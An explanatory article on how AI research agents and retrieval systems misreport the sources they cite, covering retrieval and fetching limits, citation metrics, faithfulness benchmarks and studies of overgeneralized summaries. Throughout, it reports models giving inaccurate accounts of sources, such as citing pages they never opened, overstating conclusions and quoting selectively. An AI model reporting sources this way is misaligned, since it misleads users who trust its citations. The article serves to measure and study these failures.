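# How AI Agents Misreport the Real Sources They Read

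## How an agent turns a web page into a cited claim

AI research agents are programs that use large language models to search the web, read what they find and write an answer with links to the sources. Deep research agents are larger versions that work through many pages over many steps and return a long report. Both use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes from them. Early chatbots without web access often invented references, which a reader could catch by searching for the paper. Agents that search can instead cite a real page on the right subject for a claim the page does not contain, which is harder to catch because the link works.

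Suppose a passage on a web page about a new drug reads, "In a trial of 200 adults with mild asthma, the drug cut attacks by 12%. The effect was gone at six months." A user asks an agent whether the drug works.

### From question to cited sentence

The agent first turns the question into search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages with short excerpts. In OpenAI's developer documentation for its GPT-6.2 Astra model, searching, opening a page and finding text within a page are separate actions. An agent may therefore cite a page after seeing only an excerpt of it.

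Ranking by topic does not distinguish pages that support a claim from pages that refute it. Many retrieval systems convert the query and each document into lists of numbers and pick the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a query such as "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention both X and Y, regardless of what they found. This is an argument about design that the paper does not test with measurements, and commercial search engines consider much more than similarity. Still, a page's rank is evidence of its subject and little more. Ranking also determines whose account of the trial the agent reads. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports that human testers noticed early agents choosing content farms (sites that mass-produce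 pages to rank well in searches) over academic PDFs. If a content farm has already left out the six-month result, the agent can copy the page exactly and still mislead the user.

After an agent opens a page, software has to extract the text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the tool Claude models use to read pages, lists several limits at this step. The tool does not run JavaScript, which many sites use to load their content. It may return a stored copy older than the live page, and it cuts off text beyond a limit the developer can set. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper contains about 125,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. With the documentation's sample limit of 100,000 tokens, the agent would miss roughly the last fifth of such a paper.

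In a small independent test reported in Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a tutorial that depended on JavaScript came back as a title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the site's navigation links used up the whole allowance before the tutorial began. Newer versions of the tool also let the model write code that filters a page before the model reads it. On the asthma page, a filter that kept only sentences containing "attacks" would keep the 12% and drop the six months.

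Even without such a filter, only part of what the software extracts may reach the model. OpenAI limits the amount of search material by default, though developers can adjust the limit. Some systems pass on word-for-word snippets, and others pass on model-written summaries. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) calls both "lossy compressions". A word-for-word snippet can still mislead, because its meaning can depend on the sentences around it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "snippet missing context" for an extract that becomes unclear or false on its own.

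The agent then writes notes. In systems that divide the work among several agents, the notes pass from one agent to the next, a process Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone. Notes combine facts from different pages, and the facts can lose the labels that identify their sources. "Attacks down 12%" may end up on the line above "900 children", a figure from a different trial. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that errors at intermediate steps like this one can propagate and accumulate.

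When the model drafts the report, it draws on both its notes and what it absorbed in training, and the finished sentence does not show which it used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits. In the paper's illustration, a model that already knows the capital of Germany cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the page contains the word "Berlin". Drafting can also change how certain a claim sounds. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists unwarranted confidence as one of six types of error in RAG systems, and traces some of it to a mismatch between the certainty of the answer and that of the documents.

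The last step is adding citations, though some models write them along with the text. As of June 2025, Anthropic's research product finished the report, then passed it to a separate "CitationAgent", which searched the report and the documents for places to attach links. In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version of adding citations afterwards. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions without any documents, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The passages fully supported 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model was given five passages to use as it wrote. That gap overstates the risk in a design like Anthropic's, where the draft is already based on pages the agents have read, but it does show that a passage matched to a sentence afterwards is often a poor substitute for a source used in writing it.

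Citations also vary in how precisely they point to a source. OpenAI and Google attach a web address to a stretch of the answer, and the reader has to find the relevant part of the page. Anthropic's tool can also mark the exact characters in the source document if the developer turns that feature on. A bare list of sources is even weaker evidence. According to *Citations*, xAI's documentation for its search tools, the full list includes every page the agent came across, even those it never used in the answer.

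### Four questions and four failures

Anyone checking a citation can ask whether the page exists, whether it is on the topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim keeps the context that matters. Each question takes more work to answer than the one before. A program can answer the first by requesting the address, and a glance at the title usually answers the second. The third requires someone to read the relevant passage, and the fourth may require reading the whole page.

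For an agent that searches, the two easiest checks on a citation, whether the link works and whether the page is relevant, are also the least informative. For security reasons, Anthropic's fetch tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results, so the model cannot use it to open an address it has made up. The search engine has also already selected pages by topic. The process therefore produces a working, relevant link whether or not the agent read the page properly. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

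Four kinds of misreporting recur in the research on these agents. Misattribution credits a statement to a source, speaker or author that did not make it. Conflation merges facts about different studies, people, dates or events into one statement that no source makes. An unfaithful summary restates the source but changes its meaning, for example its scope, certainty or cause. Selective quotation repeats words from the source but leaves out others that change their meaning. Broadcasters who have checked AI answers against their own journalism classify the errors somewhat differently. The examples below show each kind of misreporting applied to the asthma page. The conflation example supposes that the agent has also read about a trial of another drug in 900 children.

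| Failure | Sentence in the agent's report | Page exists? | On topic? | Supports the claim? | Context kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | The national medicines regulator found that the drug cut attacks by 12% in adults with mild asthma, an effect gone at six months. | Yes | Yes | No: the regulator is nowhere on the page | Yes |
| Conflation | In a trial of 900 children, the drug cut attacks by 12%, an effect gone at six months. | Yes | Yes | No: the 900 children belong to the other trial | No |
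| Unfaithful summary | The drug prevents attacks in people with asthma. | Yes | Yes | No: a 12% cut in mild cases has become prevention in everyone | No |
| Selective quotation | In adults with mild asthma, researchers found, the drug "cut attacks by 12%". | Yes | Yes | Yes, word for word | No: the six months are missing |

All four sentences link to the same page. A link check only confirms that the page loads, so it passes all four, just as it would pass a correct sentence. Checking the title for the words "asthma" and "drug" wouldn't catch the errors either.

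The categories overlap. If an agent paraphrases the source and leaves out the six-month result, one careful checker could call it an unfaithful summary and another a selective report. The selectively quoted sentence is the hard case to test for, because it passes the third question and fails only the fourth.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is a report's agreement with its cited source, and accuracy is its agreement with the facts. If the trial's paper gives a 12% reduction because of an arithmetic error and the true figure is 2%, an agent that writes "12%" has reported its source faithfully but told the user something false. If a later trial finds that the drug also helps children, an agent that says so but links to the trial in adults has made a true claim that its source does not contain. Wallat and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that wrong answers may have correct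 citations.

Correctness and citation support can move in opposite directions. In the 2023 experiments, Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either five full passages or summaries of ten. With the summaries, the model included more of the correct answers (43.3%, up from 40.4%), but the share of its sentences that the cited passages fully supported fell from 73.6% to 68.9%. A test that scored only correct answers would have recorded an improvement. Because the number of passages also changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of summarizing.

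Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for different things. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also caused the model to write it. The Berlin model could cite a page that supports its answer and still fail that test, if it found the page after settling on the answer. Lin and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean staying close to the user's input. Fidelity is narrower than either because it concerns only the finished sentence and the page, so a reader can check it without knowing what happened inside the model.

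### Support as entailment

Researchers mostly use textual entailment to decide whether a page supports a claim. One text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if a person who reads the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. Gao and colleagues write the test as a function φ(premise, hypothesis), which is 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The premise is all the passages cited for a statement, joined together, and the hypothesis is the statement. The asthma page entails "The trial had more than 100 participants", although those words appear nowhere on it. It does not entail "The drug is safe", though that may well be true.

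Hannah Rashkin and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a standard for human judges called "attributable to identified sources". The judge puts "According to this page" in front of the statement and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. "According to this page, the national medicines regulator found..." fails, and so do the conflated and unfaithful versions. The selectively quoted sentence probably passes, since according to the page the drug did cut attacks by 12%. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had annotators apply the standard in the context of the question and the whole response. A judge who knows that the user wants a treatment to take for years might then reject the sentence, but the standard doesn't require the judge to look for what the agent left out.

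### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues also defined two measures that turn such verdicts into a score for a whole answer. They split the answer into sentences and set aside those that need no citation, such as a question to the user. They are strict about the rest: every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic". Then:

Citation recall = (statements that their citations, taken together, fully support) ÷ (statements that need a citation)

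Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number that support part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

One example is a four-sentence answer about the asthma drug. Page A is about the trial, page B is a pharmacy's price list, and page C is about the other drug in children.

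| Statement | Cited pages | Verdict on each citation | Statement fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 200 adults with mild asthma. | A | A: full | Yes |
| The drug cut attacks by 12% and costs $40 a month. | A, B | A: partial; B: partial | Yes, by A and B together |
| It also works in children. | C | C: none | No |
| Doctors prescribe it widely. | none | none | No |

The citations support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Of the four citations, one gives full support and two give partial support that counts, so precision is (1 + 2) ÷ 4, or 75%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, called F1, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5), or 60%. In early 2023, they had people score four search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Newer systems have replaced the versions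 they tested, so these numbers are now of historical interest.

The second statement in the table gets full marks for both recall and precision, even though it leaves out the six months. These measures answer the third question about a citation but are little help with the fourth.

Adding a good citation can lower precision. Suppose the second statement also cited page D, a review article that gives both the 12% and the price. D would support the whole sentence alone, so A and B would stop counting, and precision would drop from 75% to 40% (two citations out of five), although every link in the answer would be as good as before. Gao and colleagues use a slightly different rule with the same effect here. They call a citation irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the remaining citations can do so without it. *ALiiCE* (2024) contains an example in which a reasonable citation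 counts as redundant because it backs only half of a sentence. The proposed remedy is to split sentences into single claims and check each one separately. This can be difficult because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a reader often cannot tell whether a citation that follows two claims belongs to both or only to the second.

A high citation score does not guarantee a good answer, either. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it.

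The results also depend on who or what judges the citations. Liu and colleagues used 34 human annotators, Gao and colleagues used a classifier trained to detect entailment, and Hirsch and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini. Automatic judges make mistakes too, so a recall figure from one reflects both the agent's errors and the judge's.

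## Benchmarks that supply the source documents

Researchers can test how well a model reads separately from how well it searches by giving it one or more fixed documents. They ask for a summary or an answer and check whether the documents support every claim in it. The model doesn't choose the documents, so an unsupported claim must come from misreading the text, writing it up badly or adding something from memory.

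### From ALCE to FaithBench

Gao and colleagues ran their 2023 experiments on ALCE, a benchmark they built from three sets of questions. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describes ASQA as a set of ambiguous questions with several valid short answers, ELI5 as a set of open-ended questions that need a simple explanation, and QAMPARI as a set of questions that ask for lists of entities. The model answers from supplied passages, and an entailment classifier called TRUE checks its citations.

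ALCE scores correctness separately and uses a different method for each dataset, as *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) describes. For ASQA, the score is the share of the known short answers that the response contains. For ELI5, a language model breaks a reference answer into claims, and TRUE checks whether the response entails each one. For QAMPARI, software looks for exact matches with a list of correct answers, and five correct items earn full marks for recall. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE leaves out questions that take several steps of reasoning, which make up much of the work people now give to research agents.

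*RAGTruth* (2024) used human annotators instead of a classifier to check nearly 18,000 responses for hallucinations, meaning content the source does not support, and to mark them down to the individual word. According to *LUMINA* (2025), six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, responded to every item, and the tasks were summarizing, answering questions and turning structured data into prose. The models are long out of date, but the labels have been reused. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara, a company where several of them work, used RAGTruth to help train HHEM, its classifier for detecting hallucinations.

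A citation to the whole of a long document is of little use to a reader. *LongCite* (2024) tested whether models could cite individual sentences instead, and found a lot of room for improvement. The researchers then used existing models to generate training examples with sentence-level citations, and trained two small models on them. The training reduced hallucinations and led the models to draw more evenly on the whole text, which suggests that learning to cite precisely helps a model stay faithful to its source.

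FaithBench is a deliberate collection of hard cases. According to Tamber and colleagues, the researchers took articles from Vectara's public leaderboard and ran several AI judges (language models or trained classifiers that decide whether a source supports a claim) on summaries of them. They kept 75 articles on which the judges often disagreed. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had summarized each article, and human annotators labelled the errors. They used "unwanted" for claims that contradicted the article or had no support, "benign" for additions that were missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "questionable" for unclear cases.

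By majority label, 396 of the 750 summaries (53%) contained unwanted errors, and only 203 were fully consistent with the article. Another 84 had nothing worse than benign additions, so they were accurate but not faithful to the article. Selecting hard articles inflated the error rate, so the 53% is a poor guide to everyday summarizing.

### How FACTS Grounding scores a response

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's benchmark. For each item, a human writer took a document from the web, wrote a request about it and added an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest has 32,000. The researchers checked every item by hand and removed requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. That left 1,719 items, of which they keep 859 private to make it harder for developers to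 tune models to the test.

In the first version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each response. A judge passes a response only if the document supports every claim that needs support. A second check disqualifies a response if all three judges agree that it does not address the request. A model's score is the percentage of its responses that pass, averaged over the judges.

The instructions for two of the judges include a small example. The document reads, "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." The judge gives a verdict on each of the four sentences in the response.

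| Sentence in the response | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported | The document states it. |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory | The document gives yellow as the color. |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported | The document does not mention prices. |
| Enjoy your fruit! | No support needed | The sentence makes no factual claim. |

The document supports one of the three factual claims, so a claim-by-claim score would be 33%. The response fails under the FACTS rule, and it would still fail if the sentence about prices were its only mistake and twenty other sentences were correct.

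This rule makes scores look low. If a response has 20 claims, and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported, the whole response passes with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A model with a score near 70% may therefore be getting only about one claim in fifty wrong. This is a rough guide because real errors tend to cluster, but it shows why the rule favors short, vague answers. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told that it "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". This answer is vague, but the annual report fully supports it. The second check exists to catch such answers, and it lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

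### Scores from 2024 to 2026

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, with the same documents and requests but new judges. Two other sources cover the periods between and after the papers: LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published scores, and a March 2026 newsletter on benchmarks by Mikhail Doroshenko.

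| Results from | Judges | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 83.6% |
| Mid-2025 | Probably the same three | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 87.8% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| March 2026 | Probably the same two | GPT-5.2 | 76.2% |

The drop in the middle of the table probably reflects the change in judges more than the models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and its preview are closely related. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their percentages imply that GPT-5 rejected 46 of the 68 responses that people had rejected, while Gemini 1.5 Pro with its original instructions rejected only 10. But GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 responses that people had accepted. The scores from early 2025 were therefore probably too high,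 and the later ones may be too low. Within each set of judges, the leading score rose by only two to four points.

Newer models have not always done better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the suite's separate test of whether models answer questions correctly using a search engine, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8%, up from 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's newer model was therefore much better at finding facts but no more faithful to a document it was given. OpenAI's faithfulness scores varied more, falling from 69.6% for GPT-5 to 50.0% for GPT-5.1, then rising to 76.2% for GPT-5.2, which is several releases older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

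Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and Grok 4 scored 54.7%. The top four models in December 2025 all came from Google and OpenAI, which also made the two judge models. Jacovi and colleagues had found that models rated their own output about 3% higher than other models' output. A bias of that size could reorder models with close scores, but it would not explain the 12-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

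Vectara's leaderboard is another such benchmark, though Vectara also sells HHEM, the classifier that does the scoring. Each model summarizes a set of articles, HHEM gives every summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The original articles were short, with a median of about 217 words, and the best models had similar scores. In November 2025 Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, and hallucination rates rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%.

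Tamber and colleagues proposed a different judge for the same task. FaithJudge is a language model that grades a summary after reading other summaries of the same article and the errors people marked in them. On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash has a hallucination rate of 6.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.7%, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 models therefore did well on three tests with different judges, which makes their lead more believable than a single score would. GPT-5's position is less clear because it came near the top in FACTS Grounding but had a hallucination rate above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard.

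### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did badly on these tests at first. In the January 2025 FACTS results, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini came last with about 62%, well behind the older GPT-4o at 78.8%. Under the new judges, o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model and scored 45.6%. Vectara also reports high error rates for "thinking models" as a group.

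But the pattern does not hold across developers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also reasoning models, were both among the top three in the December 2025 FACTS results. On the FaithJudge poster, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 has a lower hallucination rate (9.8%) than GPT-4.1 (11.9%). These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

A comparison within a single model comes closer. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-4.1 summarized texts from eight datasets, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. With the prompt, its average faithfulness score fell from 72.2 to 60.9 on AlignScore, an automatic measure, but hardly changed on a second measure, SummaC (34.1 to 33.0). The larger drop is weak evidence because Tamber and colleagues found that AlignScore performed close to chance when it graded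 whole summaries on FaithBench. The comparison also tests a model told to reason, which may behave differently from one trained to reason.

Models seem to make more errors in their reasoning than in their answers. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave small reasoning models questions along with a text that contained the evidence, and found that their written reasoning strayed from the text more often than their final answers did. A correct answer could rest on a step the text did not support. *GRACE* (June 2026), a benchmark, grades each step separately. It found that 30.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's steps were unfaithful to the supplied text, compared with averages of 23.8% for three open-weight models (models anyone can download) of 27 to 35 billion parameters and 43.7% for five smaller ones. In the part of GRACE that tests inference, the two most common errors were claims that went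 further than the text and misreadings of the text's argument.

These percentages are not comparable with FACTS scores, because a model can recover from a bad step before it answers. But an agent may record an unsupported step in its notes and carry it into the report.

### Longer inputs

Vectara divided its articles into ten groups by length and found that error rates generally rose with length. Error rates were also higher for complex texts, such as an electronic device's technical manual, than for simple ones. Part of the length effect may arise because the prompt allows a summary of up to 20% of the original's length, so longer articles permit longer summaries with more claims that could be wrong.

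Short factual questions avoid that problem. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included trap questions about people or things that do not exist in the documents, so any specific answer is an invention. With 32,000 tokens of text, 17 of 35 models invented answers to more than a quarter of the traps. At 128,000 tokens only 5 of 26 models stayed below 10%, and at 200,000 none did. The effect of length varied widely between models. From the shortest length to the longest, GLM 4.6 went from 7% to 70%, while Qwen3 Next 80B rose only from 7% to 10%. These are best-case figures, taken at whichever settings produced the fewest inventions for each model.

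*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) used the same kind of trap and found nearly the opposite for that Qwen model. The model invented answers to 40.9% of the traps at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. The other study's choice of best settings may explain some of the difference. Longer inputs are a risk for many models, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and how it is run.

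Traps also test whether a model notices that the answer is absent, which is a narrower skill than faithful reporting. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* therefore scores them separately from questions that require the model to find the right document and read it correctly. An agent needs both skills, since many of the pages it opens will not contain the answer.

The effect of having several documents is harder to isolate, because tests that add documents usually make the input longer too.

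### Errors that fixed documents hide

A model in these tests has advantages that an agent lacks. Someone has chosen a relevant document and checked that its text is readable. Jacovi and colleagues discarded PDFs that text recognition had garbled, while an agent on the open web may read such a page and cite it. The prompts for FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard also tell the model to use only the supplied text. People rarely give an agent that instruction, so more material from the model's memory may enter the report.

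The model also writes directly from the document, usually in a single pass, so these tests skip the note-taking in which an agent can attribute a number to the wrong study. A research agent must do well on these tests to be faithful, but they leave most of its process untested.

Omissions are the largest gap in these benchmarks. A response that gives the asthma drug's 12% cut in attacks but leaves out the six months would pass the FACTS test of support, just as it would get full marks for citation recall and precision. It also answers the user's question, so the second check should not disqualify it. Vectara's length limit requires the model to leave out most of an article, and HHEM checks only what the model includes.

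ALCE's correctness scores come closer to measuring omissions because they compare the response with reference answers fixed in advance. The asthma response would lose points only if its reference answer included the six months.

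## Comparisons of summaries and quotations with the whole source

To find what a summary left out, a checker has to start from the source. The studies below compare a model's version with the complete text to see whether the model states the conclusions more broadly or more firmly than the source does.

### Overgeneralized summaries of scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts and 100 full-length medical articles from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Two coders went through the originals and the summaries and marked a text's conclusions as "generalized" if they had at least one of these features:

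- They described a whole category without saying how many of its members the result covered, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- They gave the result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people studied.
- They recommended an action that followed from the result.

One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The model correctly identified which drug did better but left out the 90-day period and the osteoarthritis diagnosis.

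Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. The summaries had many more, and for most models the number rose when the prompt told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model (tested March 2025) | Generalized, plain request | Generalized, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
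| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, but they tried only one wording and did not test this explanation. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, though people who use a chatbot's website often cannot change that setting.

The 100 full articles also had summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. Because this figure compares odds, the models' summaries were less than 4.85 times as likely to contain a generalized conclusion. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about 76%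 of the models' summaries would have. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might generalize more often.

The coding counts small changes as errors, along with large ones. In one such error, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract had "was associated", but kept the comparison group and the restriction to adults with obesity. A reader could fairly object that this change of tense misleads nobody.

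In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions in different wordings and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how widely each finding applied. People rated past-tense versions only 0.36 points lower than bare present-tense ones, and versions with "might" or "the study suggests" 0.30 points lower. When asked which wording best reports a typical significant result, only 6% of people chose the bare present tense, while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did.

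Models can also report a source too cautiously. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) counts it as an error when a model writes that a source "claims" or "suggests" something the source presents as proved. Overly cautious errors were rare in the 2025 tests. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of three.

### Overstated conclusions in 2026 models

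No direct replication on 2026 models seems to exist. The nearest equivalent is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which covers long reports with many sources. "Smoothing" means drawing a stronger or broader conclusion than the cited documents, taken together, justify. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searches the full cited documents for support, and a second searches them for anything that limits or contradicts it. An AI judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as materially misleading.

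On the largest of four question sets, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The Claude models had been the most faithful in the 2025 study, but it used single abstracts. A model that summarizes one text well may still overstate the combined findings of twenty.

These percentages may be too high. A human annotator also scored a sample of the conclusions, and gave 3 or more to only 62% of those that the judge had scored 3 or more. The wide gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6 is harder to explain by judging error alone.

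Some reports omit the conditions under which a result held. One stated that a family of image-recognition models needs "substantially fewer parameters" than its rivals, but the cited papers showed an advantage only in particular comparisons. Other reports combine separate findings into an untested claim. For example, a report might cite three techniques that each make a model faster and conclude that all three together will keep a very large model fast, although nobody has tried them together.

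Part of the cause is that the agents read little of what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had the two models write their reports again, this time with the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Claude Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
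|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions worked best when the model had the evidence it needed to follow them. This suggests that asking a model to match its claims to evidence is more useful than warning it generally against mistakes. The 2025 result about asking for accuracy does not contradict this, because the prompts and measures were different.

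Abstracts can cause a similar problem. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a language model judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model rated the result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section, where authors tend to qualify their claims. An agent that cannot get past a paywall also has only the abstract to work from. The study tested one model on papers from one publisher's journals.

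A model can read the evidence and still overstate it. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 had to say whether shoulder blade surgery improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. It acknowledged that there were no randomized trials, then answered "yes" when the correct option was "no evidence". The paper describes such overstatement as frequent.

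Other recent results look better. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of 50 papers. They found 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. However, they checked each statement on its own, and most smoothed conclusions also have some support. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared experts' summaries of a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation with summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. The study used only one consensus statement and one output for each prompt, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

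### Genuine quotations that mislead

A summary can mislead even when every word is copied from the source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) was the first study to classify and count the ways this happens. It covered 16 programs that build summaries by copying sentences or parts of sentences. Each summarized the same 100 news articles, and human annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of the 1,600 summaries.

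| Problem | What happens | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" or "he" refers to something different in the summary. | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent in the summary. | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | Joined extracts imply a connection that the source does not make. | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A word such as "but" survives without the sentence it responds to. | 10.7% |
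| Other misleading information | The selection itself leaves a wrong impression. | 4.9% |

One article was about an Indian army expedition to remove trash from Mount Everest. A program copied "More than 200 climbers have died" and followed it with "to clean up the trash", so its text reads as if the climbers died collecting litter. In the article, they died trying to climb the mountain.

These programs are much simpler than today's language models, so the 30.3% figure can't be applied to current agents. But an agent that strings together short quotations can make any of these errors. The last type is the hardest to detect automatically. None of the five existing measures that Zhang, Wan and Bansal tried had a correlation above 0.12 with the annotators' judgments of this type, and their new measure reached only 0.05.

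In a trial that Peters and Chin-Yee used, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index (BMI). If a parent asks an agent whether dulaglutide would help a diabetic teenager lose weight, and the agent replies, "In a trial in young people with type 2 diabetes, dulaglutide 'was superior to placebo'," the parent could wrongly conclude that it would, because the quotation leaves out that the drug was superior at controlling blood sugar.

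The abstract contains those four words in that order, and the agent has described the patients correctly. A program that searches the page for the quotation will find it. An AI judge that compares the reply with the abstract will probably accept the reply, because dulaglutide was superior to placebo in the trial. But the parent will conclude that dulaglutide helps with weight, which is the opposite of what the trial found.

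To notice the omission, a checker would have to know what the parent asked and read the source sentence to its last clause, which gives the BMI result. The same quotation would be fair in reply to a question about blood sugar.

The missing context is often further away. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes a system that answered a question about Indian law with the quotation "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The page was a quiz, and the sentence was one of the statements for students to assess. A checker would have to read the line above the quotation to see this. In a scientific paper, the qualifying result may be in a table or the discussion section, so a checker would have to read the whole paper to be sure the quotation isn't misleading.

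### Altered and incomplete quotations

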